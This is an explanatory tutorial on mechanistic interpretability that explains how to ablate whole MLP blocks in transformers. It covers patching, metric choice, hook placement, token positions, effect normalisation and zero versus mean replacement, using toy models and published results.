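# Ablating whole MLP blocks to locate computation in transformers, and what to do when neurons are unstable

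## Background: MLP blocks, neurons and interventions on a running model

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. Each layer contains attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a "feedforward network". To ablate a whole MLP block, a researcher replaces its entire output while the model runs, then measures how much worse the model does at some task. Repeating this for each layer shows roughly which layers the task depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

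Such a map takes little work to make, but readers can easily overinterpret it. Removing a block can ruin the task even if the model computes the answer elsewhere. To see why, it helps to know what a block takes as input and what it adds.

### A transformer layer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, as the possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every component in every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the architecture. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream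 as a shared communication channel, in which all later layers can use whatever one layer adds.

Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of linearly transformed stream vectors, and adds the result to the stream where it stands. The MLP block then works on each position separately, as the architecture review in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) stresses. At the last word of a sentence, therefore, the block has no access to the first word unless some head has already brought it over. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this at each position:

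$$x_{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

A few models, GPT-J among them, run the two steps in parallel instead.

The equations leave out normalisation, the rescaling that modern models apply to the stream before each component takes its input. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one block's output also changes how strongly everything else in the stream reaches later components.

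After the last layer, the unembedding matrix maps the residual stream to logits. The final stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP block. Apart from the last normalisation, the logits are therefore also a sum with one term for each of these, so a block's contribution is a separate term that one can remove.

### The block as a sum over neurons

A plain MLP block has two weight matrices. The first, $W_{\text{in}}$, maps the stream to a longer vector of hidden values; a nonlinear function $g$ acts on each value separately; the second, $W_{\text{out}}$, maps the result back to the width of the stream. Ferrando and colleagues rewrite the product as a sum:

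$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_{u} n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

Each term is one neuron's contribution. The neuron's activation $n_u$ is a number that changes from token to token, while its output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$ is fixed after training. The block adds a weighted sum of these fixed vectors to the stream, plus a constant bias in models such as GPT-2. Ablating the block replaces the whole sum at once.

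Llama, OLMo, Gemma and many other recent models use a gated variant. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out how it works. A gated neuron has three weight vectors in place of two, and its activation is a product:

$$n_u = \text{Swish}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\,(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

Swish is a smooth curve close to $\max(0, z)$ that dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs (Gemma uses a similar curve, GeLU). The second factor can be positive or negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. The sum over neurons has the same form as before, with the new $n_u$ replacing the old.

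"Neuron" here means a hidden unit after the nonlinearity, and after the gate if there is one, but before the output matrix. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead uses the word for a single dimension of any hidden vector. This difference matters when comparing neuron counts between papers.

The nonlinearity $g$ gives a mathematical reason to study neurons individually. Without it, one could rotate the hidden vector by any orthogonal matrix and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no coordinate would be more likely to be meaningful than any mixture of coordinates. Because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, such a rotation would generally change the output. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be individually meaningful. This does not guarantee that every neuron is meaningful,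 and many neurons do not keep their roles from one training run to the next.

GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons in each MLP block. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined all 98,304 of these neurons. Ablating the model's MLP blocks one at a time takes 24 ablations per prompt, compared with 98,304 for its neurons. In five newer small models, with two to four billion parameters, Li and Subramani counted between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

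### Ablation, patching and the terms around them

An ablation replaces a component's output during a run so that some or all of its information about the input is lost. The replacement may be zeros, an average or something else, and the choice changes the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component $A$ in a model $M$ as a gap in performance:

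$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

Here $M^{\setminus A}$ is the model with $A$ ablated and $P$ is the average loss on the task, so a larger gap means a more important component.

Patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on another, chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of every MLP block. She then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one block's output with the saved one, and checks whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching changes only the information that differs between the two prompts, whereas an ablation damages everything the block was contributing, which might concern the landmark, the language of the prompt or the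 fact that the sentence states a location.

Many studies measure the outcome with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here Rome minus Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than other measures. It is close to linear in the residual stream, so each component shifts it by a definite amount, and components that raise both cities' scores equally don't affect it.

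A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A seed is the random starting point that makes two training runs with the same settings turn out differently. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B across its checkpoints.

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what a patient can no longer do after a lesion there. Ablation applies the same reasoning to a network, testing whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation in nearly the same terms and calls it a common first step. Patching draws more on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the ways in which a cause can act. Judea Pearl gave a formal account of direct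 and indirect effects in 2001, and Jesse Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020 in a study of gender bias. The total effect of an intervention on a transformer is the change in the output when later components may react to it, and the direct effect is the change when the experimenter holds them fixed.

A third source is the "Circuits" programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues began in 2020 with image models. A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues trace how the idea spread to language models through work on induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text) and the circuit for indirect object identification. In that task, a model must complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

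### Three meanings of "the computation happens here"

Suppose ablating the MLP block in layer 10 halves the logit difference, and a researcher concludes that "the computation happens in layer 10". She could mean that the behaviour requires the block, that the block's output carries the information that decides the answer, or that the block computes this information rather than passing on what earlier components computed. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and requires separate evidence.

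A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda helps distinguish them. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two together and raises the logit of "Prize". We can modify the circuit so that the neuron's output vector points in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits, and add a layer 2 whose MLP block only converts that vector into one that the unembedding maps to "Prize".

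**The behaviour needs the block.** Ablation tests this claim directly. In the toy, ablating the head, the neuron or the layer 2 block breaks the completion, so the behaviour needs all three. Ablation shows this only for the prompts and replacement value used. Quirke (2026) notes in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that necessity does not identify what information a component carries or why the model needs it. A block that helps with fluent English in general will also appear necessary. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) raises the same worry about whole sets of components, since a few can score highly because they are generally important, without carrying anything specific to the task.

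**The output carries the deciding information.** Patching is the better tool for testing this claim. Inserting the layer 2 block's output from the "Nobel Peace" run into a run on two random words makes the toy model predict "Prize" again. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) counts such a restoration as evidence that the component encodes information that helps cause the behaviour. Patching in the head's output doesn't restore "Prize", because that output contains "Nobel" but the prediction also depends on "Peace".

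With well-chosen inputs, patching can also show *which* information a component or connection carries. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to output one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ specifies which digit. The textbook solution is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$. A linear readout recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$) from the residual stream at the position of $D$, which suggested that the model computes the quotient there and sends it on. Cutting the attention route from that position to the output positions reduced accuracy from 99.83% to 32.06%. This drop is consistent with that explanation, but other explanations fit it equally well.

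So they patched the route from donor prompts that differed in one ingredient at a time. The models kept giving the original answer in every case when the donor had another $N$ or another $B$. Donors with another $D$ changed the answer to the donor's in 99.84% of cases. The route therefore carries $D$ but not the quotient, even though the quotient is readable where the route starts. This was an attention route, but the same design works on an MLP block's output.

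Patching needs its own controls. Quirke studied a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that seemed a good candidate for carrying the operation in time arithmetic. Ablating it hurt the task, and restoring its original output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an output taken from a prompt with the *same* operation as the target prompt raised it by 1.338. The patch had moved general features of the prompt, which would have looked like a transfer of "addition" without the second measurement.

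**The block computes the information.** The layer 2 block in the toy passes both earlier tests because the behaviour needs it and its output carries the answer, but the neuron in layer 1 did the combining. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an output saved from a clean run comes from a component that had already received clean results from every earlier layer.

Ablating a block's output cannot show whether the block computes the answer or only moves it to a direction that later layers read. Suppose the layer 10 blocks of two models output the same vectors, and the later layers respond to them in the same way. In one model, the stream entering the block already contains the answer, in a direction that the later layers ignore. In the other, it contains only the information needed to compute the answer. Replacing the block's output with the same value in both models causes the same drop in performance,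 because the difference between them is in the block's input, which the ablation does not change. A better replacement value or a more sensitive metric would therefore not distinguish them.

A block could also plausibly just relay its input. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, constructs both plain and gated MLPs that return their input unchanged. In trained models, Gerstner and Schütze found many "enrichment neurons", whose output vector points roughly the same way as the direction they detect. These dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models they examined. Such weights may indicate relaying, but they don't establish it. The two directions only have to match roughly, so a neuron that detects "Ireland" and adds "Dublin" could also count as an enrichment neuron, and that neuron would be retrieving a fact.

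Evidence for the third claim has to relate what enters the block to what leaves it. Path patching can do this, because it changes one component's output only as it reaches another chosen component. In the toy example, suppose we feed the model random words but give the layer 2 block the neuron's output from the clean run. The block still produces "Prize", so it was relaying the neuron's result. The neuron itself needs both the head's copy of "Nobel" and the embedding of "Peace", so restoring only one of them doesn't restore its output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that a satisfactory mechanistic explanation must identify the algorithm as well as its place in the network, and only experiments like these begin to identify the algorithm. Their results are harder to interpret in a real model, because when several earlier components each hold part of the answer, those parts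 can look just like inputs from which the block computes it.

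## Running a sweep over the MLP blocks

A sweep repeats one intervention for every MLP block and records how much the behaviour degrades each time. The loop is easy to program and takes little compute. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, swept all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, including controls, in 199 seconds on one Apple processor without a graphics card. The difficult choices come before the sweep starts, and several of them can change which blocks look important.

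### The behaviour and the metric

The behaviour has to be something one can score on every prompt, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The metric should vary continuously, which accuracy does not. In Huang's study, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It got 99.5% right on a copying task that shows four words, repeats the first three and asks for the fourth. An ablation could make the model much less confident on that task without changing its top choice on any prompt. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 on the additions and −0.83 on copying, so it could fall on both tasks.

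Probability is continuous but distorts the size of effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes one such attention head in GPT-2 small. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the run under test, so the head could lower it by 0.03 at most, and the search missed the head until logit difference was used instead. Computing several metrics takes almost no extra compute, since they all come from the same runs. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise checking the two logits separately, because the difference can shrink when the wrong answer's logit rises as well as when the right answer's falls.

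A toy model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It has two MLP blocks and no normalisation. The input $x$ is +1 or −1, equally often, and the correct answer is the sign of $x$. Block 1 always writes $h = 3$ to the residual stream, whatever the input. Block 2 takes $x$ and $h$ from the stream and writes their product to an answer channel $S$, which equals the logit for "plus" minus the logit for "minus". The margin in favour of the correct answer is then

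$$x \cdot S = x \cdot (x \cdot h) = x^2 h = 3.$$

Zeroing block 2 sets $S$ to 0, which reduces the margin from 3 to 0. The metric needs the factor $x$ because, with block 2 intact, $S$ is +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half. The average of $S$ is therefore 0 with or without the block, and a researcher who averaged $S$ would conclude that the block does nothing.

### The prompts

Zero ablation needs only ordinary prompts on which the intact model does well. If the clean logit difference is already near zero, an ablation has little performance to remove. Patching needs pairs of prompts whose tokens line up position by position. Tokenisers can break this alignment without any visible sign in the text. Huang used only single-token words and discarded any example in which appending the answer changed the question's tokenisation.

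The difference between paired prompts determines what the sweep can find. In the indirect-object sentence about John and Mary, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the answer, but it also moves the answer from the second name to the first. A sweep on this pair therefore finds both blocks that handle the name and blocks that handle its position. Swapping the two names throughout changes the answer but keeps it as the second name, so the sweep finds only blocks that handle the name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts like this one for exploration, and a much wider range of prompts for testing a finished hypothesis.

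The researcher should set some of the prompts aside before computing any effects. Huang generated 200 copying prompts, used half of them to select heads, and measured the selected heads on the other half.

### The point of intervention

The natural place to ablate a block is the point where its output joins the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by multiplying the output of each component by a gate $\xi$. For an MLP block, in the notation used for a transformer layer above,

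$$x^{l} = x_{\text{mid}} + \xi_l\,\text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

with $\xi_l = 1$ in the intact model and $\xi_l = 0$ in the ablated one. The gate sits in a hook, a small function that the researcher attaches to part of the model and that can alter the output of that part as the model runs. The weights stay as they are. Every later layer takes in the altered stream, so the ablation removes whatever those layers would have done with the block's output, as well as its own contribution to the logits.

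A hook in the wrong place still changes the model's answers, so the error is easy to miss. Huang found such a hook while auditing an existing program for ablating attention heads. In GPT-2, an attention layer joins the vectors of its twelve heads end to end, then mixes them by multiplying the result by an output matrix. The program zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing. That slice could contain contributions from all twelve heads, so the program never ablated one head on its own. Huang moved the hook to the input of the output matrix, where each head still has its own slice, and repeated the sweep on the copying task. The correlation between the old and new effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001.

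Neurons come before the MLP block's output matrix, so zeroing coordinate 500 of the block's *output* removes a little of every neuron's contribution instead of removing neuron 500. A sweep over neurons is open to this error, but a sweep over whole blocks avoids it by replacing every coordinate of the output. Whole-block sweeps have other pitfalls. Zeroing all the neurons leaves behind the constant bias that models like GPT-2 add after the output matrix. Hooking the layer instead of the MLP block is far worse, because it wipes out the residual stream, including everything that earlier layers put there. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope* that replacing the whole stream with its mean harms a model far more than doing the same to the output of one MLP or attention layer, which is typically a small fraction of the stream.

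These mistakes are easy to test for. Before the main run, Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes exactly the requested slice and that removing the hook restores the original output. For an MLP block, the equivalent test checks that the hooked vector equals the residual stream after the block minus the residual stream before it.

That test would catch a problem that arises in the Gemma models. Lieberum and colleagues show an RMSNorm at the end of each Gemma 2 block as well as at the start, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes normalisation before and after for its models. The MLP module's output therefore differs from the vector added to the stream. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, checked whether the hooked outputs added up to the change in the stream. The median relative error was 0.94 with hooks on the Gemma-2 modules themselves and $8.0 \times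 10^{-8}$ with hooks after the extra norms. Names in the code are a poor guide to where to place the hooks, because `post_attention_layernorm` is an extra norm on the attention output in Gemma-2 but the norm *before* the MLP block in Llama and Qwen.

The choice between inserting a replacement before or after the output RMSNorm matters for some replacement values and not others. RMSNorm maps a vector of zeros to zeros, so zero ablation gives the same result on either side. So does a complete output saved from another run, if it is inserted at the point where it was saved. A mean output gives different results because outputs from different prompts partly cancel, which makes their mean shorter than a typical output. The mean stays short if it is inserted after the norm, but if it is inserted before, the norm rescales it to roughly the usual length, and the residual stream receives a full-sized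 vector that may resemble no real output.

Whether a layer runs attention and the MLP in sequence or in parallel matters mainly for comparisons. GPT-J and Phi-2 run them in parallel, from the same input. Zeroing the MLP block leaves the same layer's attention untouched in either layout, but zeroing the attention also changes the MLP block's input if the layer is sequential. Attention therefore has one more route to the output in a sequential model, so a larger effect from zeroing it is weaker evidence that attention matters more than the MLP in that layer. The ablations differ more in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), which skips whole layers in a Qwen model but zeroes only one of two parallel paths, attention or a recurrent component, in the layers of a Falcon model. The paper therefore warns against comparing effect sizes between the two models.

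Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs, do not cause this problem when ablating whole blocks. Vicidomini observes that the layer still adds the chosen experts' combined output to the residual stream as a single term, which one can remove like any other.

### Token positions

An MLP block runs separately at every token position, so a researcher can ablate it at all positions or only some. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* applies its gate at every position. This is the simplest choice, but the measured effect combines whatever the block does at the subject of the sentence, the punctuation and the final word.

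Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, studied unstable gradients in the training of Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that takes image patches directly as tokens, and traced them to the MLP blocks of layers 19–21 at the image tokens. To find out how much these blocks contribute to the forward pass, Lee zeroed their outputs and measured the loss on 80 prompts that ask for the location of a marked liver lesion in CT images. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. The model had not been trained on this task, and its loss with nothing ablated was 0.653.

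| MLP outputs zeroed at | Layers | Change in loss | Prompts that got worse (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| image tokens | 19–21 | +0.044 | 49 |
| text tokens | 19–21 | +0.678 | 80 |
| all tokens | 19–21 | +0.696 | 80 |
| image tokens | 4–6 | +0.621 | 80 |
| image tokens | 10–12 | +0.082 | 58 |
| image tokens | 13–15 | +0.011 | 38 |
| image tokens | 16–18 | +0.026 | 41 |
| image tokens | 22–24 | +0.040 | 43 |
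| image tokens | 28–30 | −0.045 | 23 |
| image tokens | 40–42 | +0.377 | 80 |
| image tokens | 19 only | +0.003 | 43 |
| image tokens | 20 only | −0.058 | 22 |
| image tokens | 21 only | −0.002 | 38 |

Removing the blocks of layers 19–21 at text tokens raised the loss about fifteen times as much as removing them at image tokens, even though images take up most of Lee's CT prompts (2,100 to 3,200 of 2,400 to 3,600 tokens). The "all tokens" row shows that the task needs these blocks, but the other rows make it unlikely that they process the scan. Some MLP blocks do matter at image tokens, since zeroing layers 4–6 there made every one of the 80 answers worse. Lee adds that testing one task on an untuned model cannot show that the mid-depth blocks are unused at image tokens in general.

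Text positions also have a built-in advantage. The answer is text, so they presumably include the positions where the model predicts it, and a block's output there can reach the logits directly. A block at an image token can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries its output forward. This also provides a way to check the code. No attention follows the MLP block in the last layer, so if zeroing its output anywhere except at the position of the prediction changes the score, the hook is wrong.

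Conclusions about which token positions matter also depend on the metric. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and added up the effects at each token of the subject's name. The last token of the name had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when the same patches were measured in logit difference.

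### One block at a time, then groups

Once these choices are made, the researcher runs the intact model on every prompt and stores the scores. She then repeats the run once for each MLP block, with only that block ablated. She keeps a score for every prompt and every block, because she can't compute confidence intervals later from averages alone.

Ablation breaks a working run. With paired prompts, one can also restore a broken run by inserting outputs from a clean run into a run on the corrupted prompt. The two directions can find different components. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, a breaking sweep finds the head that copies "Nobel", but a restoring sweep misses it because the head's output is useless without "Peace". Heimersheim and Nanda describe the opposite case, in which either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the answer. Breaking A has no effect while B works, and vice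 versa, so a breaking sweep misses both, but restoring either one brings the answer back. Which components a sweep misses therefore depends on how the circuit's components combine, which the researcher doesn't yet know.

Another common design ablates a window of adjacent MLP blocks and slides it up the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends trying single blocks first and using windows only where single blocks have small effects, because in its factual-recall tests a window's joint effect usually peaked at least 20% higher than the sum of its blocks' separate effects. A window's score measures the joint effect of all its blocks, so crediting it to the middle layer is a mistake.

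How far a group departs from the sum of its parts is itself informative. For two components A and B with drops $D_A$ and $D_B$, and a drop $D_{AB}$ when both are missing, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - (D_A + D_B).$$

We can do the same calculation for three blocks from Lee's table. At image tokens, the changes from ablating layers 19, 20 and 21 separately add up to −0.057, a slight improvement, but ablating them together gave a change of +0.044, so even the sign depends on whether the blocks are ablated separately or together. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses the same subtraction to measure interactions between an attention head and an MLP block. It notes that in two of its three pairs the MLP block came before the head, so any influence between them had to run from the block to the head.

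Some drops are negative, meaning the score improves without the block. Zeroing layer 20 at image tokens lowered Lee's loss by 0.058. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) reports a gain in a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. It ablated MLP or attention outputs in twelve windows of three layers each, and for each condition trained a new probe (a small readout model) to estimate scene depth from the final layer. Removing the last MLP window raised the depth score from 0.506 to 0.584. Removing the last attention window raised it by only 0.031, and removing the last MLP window of the same model before its robot training raised it by 0.015, so the gain was not a general result of deleting late layers. The gain is in what a probe can recover, and the paper does not claim that the robot would act better. Vicidomini found that the truth of a statement became easier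 to read from the stream in all nine models tested when MLP outputs were zeroed over a band of three layers. Only Lee's result shows a model doing better at its task, because Lee measured the model's own loss on that task.

### From scores to effects

Let $y(x)$ be the metric on prompt $x$, with higher values better, and $m_l$ the output of block $l$. Following McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write $\text{do}(m_l = \tilde m_l)$ for the act of setting that output to a replacement $\tilde m_l$ and letting the rest of the model run on. The raw drop over $N$ prompts is

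$$D_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y(x_i) - y\big(x_i \mid \text{do}(m_l = \tilde m_l)\big)\Big].$$

McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so damage is negative in their plots. When the metric is a loss, lower is better, so the order also has to be reversed to make damage positive.

A raw drop of 2 in logit difference means one thing when the clean value is 3 and another when it is 12. Dividing by the full range puts tasks on a common scale:

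$$\hat D_l = \frac{\bar y_{\text{clean}} - \bar y_l}{\bar y_{\text{clean}} - \bar y_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $\bar y_l$ is the average score with block $l$ ablated, and $\bar y_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a model that has lost the behaviour, usually the average on the corrupted prompts. A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the ablation did as much harm as corrupting the prompt. For a restoring experiment, the numerator becomes $\bar y_l - \bar y_{\text{ref}}$, and 1 means full recovery. Values outside this range can occur and should stay in the results. Averaging before dividing is safer, because otherwise a few prompts with nearly equal clean and corrupted scores can dominate the result. Lee's table has no corrupted run to divide by, so its entries are raw changes in loss, which can be compared with each other but not with those from another task.

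In the toy model, the raw drop for block 2 is 3. With a margin of 0 as the reference, the normalised drop is 1.

The raw drop is a total effect. The direct effect counts only the change that the missing vector itself makes to the logits. For the logit difference at the final position of a model with a final RMSNorm, it is

$$D_l^{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(m_l - \tilde m_l)\,G\,(w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}}),$$

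where $w_{\text{correct}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two answers, $G$ is the learned scale of the final norm, and $\sigma$ is the number by which that norm divided the stream in the intact run. McGrath and colleagues hold $\sigma$ fixed in this way, which makes the calculation linear, so the direct effects of different blocks add up. It needs no extra runs for zero ablation, only the stored outputs. The total effect lets $\sigma$ change. The gap between the two quantities therefore includes some rescaling by the final norm as well as the reactions of later components.

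In the toy, nothing comes after block 2, so its two effects are equal, and both are 3. Block 1 writes only to $h$, so its direct effect on the answer is 0, even if ablating it changes the margin.

McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of ablating each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on prompts about facts. For most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger, even though losing a block can also disrupt the components that use its output, because later components changed their outputs in ways that offset part of the damage. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. A table of results should therefore specify which effect it contains, and the direct effect is no substitute for the ablation, although it takes less compute to measure.

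### Intervals and held-out prompts

The drop varies from prompt to prompt, so each average needs an interval. Huang uses the bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples of prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, computes the average drop in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. The bootstrap should resample the drop on each prompt, not the clean and ablated scores separately, because some prompts are hard with or without the block and the subtraction removes that variation. Replacement outputs taken from randomly chosen prompts add more noise. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements per prompt and still recommend a reasonably large sample.

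Lee gives no intervals for the ablations, but the counts of worsened prompts allow a rough check. If zeroing layers 19–21 at image tokens were as likely to help a prompt as to harm it, a split at least as uneven as 49 to 31 would occur about 6% of the time, so the 0.044 could be noise. The improvement from zeroing layer 20 is much harder to dismiss, since a split as uneven as 22 to 58 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

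Selection causes a further bias. The block with the largest drop among 24 probably owes part of its lead to luck with the prompts, so its measured drop will tend to be too large. Choosing the blocks on one half of the prompts and reporting their drops on the other half, set aside at the start, corrects for this. Huang's five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 per head on the held-out prompts, with an interval from 0.353 to 0.474, and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974). These results rule out a lucky draw of prompts, but not a misplaced hook, which would alter the same wrong numbers in both halves and could replicate just as well. They also don't show what an unrelated disturbance of the same size would have done.

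## Replacing a block's output with a constant: zero, mean and optimal values

The simplest replacement for a block's output in a sweep is a constant vector, which is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about the input. Researchers mostly use zeros, the block's average output, or the constant that harms the model's performance least, and this choice can determine whether a block appears essential or unimportant.

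### What zero and the mean remove

Let $m(x)$ be a block's output on prompt $x$, and $\mu$ its average over a reference set of prompts. The output splits into a fixed part and a part that depends on the prompt:

$$m(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation of the same component can give different results. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, describe zero ablation as equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation as equivalent to replacing it with a bias, a fixed vector added to the residual stream.

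In the two-block model from the previous section, zeroing block 1 sets $h$ to 0, so block 2 also writes 0 and the margin drops from 3 to 0. Replacing block 1's output with its mean changes nothing, because block 1 writes 3 on every input. Block 2 writes +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half, so its mean is 0, and replacing its output with the mean is the same as zeroing it.

| Replacement | Drop for block 1 | Drop for block 2 |
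|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 0 | 3 |

Both rows are correct. The model fails without block 1, but only block 2's output depends on $x$.

Trained models contain extreme cases of block 1's behaviour. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined a few entries of the residual stream whose values are very large and vary little compared with their mean. Setting them to zero where they first appeared raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 5,729 on WikiText in one model and to infinity in another. Setting them to their means left perplexity almost unchanged, at 4.88 and 5.47. A block that writes such an entry could therefore look indispensable under zero ablation and almost unnecessary under mean ablation.

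The two methods agree when $\mu$ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in each grammatical phenomenon it studied, using both methods. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations were around 0.0001 or less, the two sets of performance drops correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many means were far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating five attention heads lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the data.

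These studies ablated units and heads, and an MLP block's average output may be much larger than theirs. A researcher can check how large it is by comparing the length of $\mu$ with the typical length of $m(x)$ before starting the sweep. The choice of replacement may change the sizes of the drops without changing the top of the ranking. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the layer 0 MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked first out of 24 groups of components on factual recall, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or an output from another prompt.

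### A value the block never produces

A block's mean output may be unlike any output it actually produces. Block 2 in the toy writes +3 or −3, never the mean, 0. This does no harm in the toy, because the answer channel feeds only the logits. Suppose we add a block 3 that squares $S$ and, whenever it gets 9, raises the logits of both "plus" and "minus" above those of every other word. Mean ablation of block 2 would then also switch off block 3, and the model might answer with an unrelated word. The abnormal value causes this damage, since inserting +3 on every input would also remove all information about $x$ but would keep block 3 working.

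*Beyond Importance* is too generous in treating mean ablation as free of such shocks by construction. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports objections from proponents of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that draws its replacements from real inputs. They argue that a mean can take the model outside its normal range in an unprincipled way, that its effects on performance are unpredictable, and that it can remove variation the model depends on. The paper still uses means. It found even one part of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy, and considers the loss of rigour tolerable. According to *MIB*, several studies prefer to insert outputs from other prompts so that a component only takes values it actually produces.

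Another response is to set each neuron to its most frequent value, which *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) calls peak ablation. The paper studies neurons inside attention layers. Most have values clustered symmetrically around zero, but some have two peaks, both away from zero. With half of these neurons ablated at random, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.05% to 51.30% with peak values, 49.71% with means and 48.03% with zeros. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, the order reversed once 90% of the neurons were ablated, with accuracy at 11.20% for zeros, 10.46% for means and 6.37% for peak values. The differences in a vision transformer were not significant.

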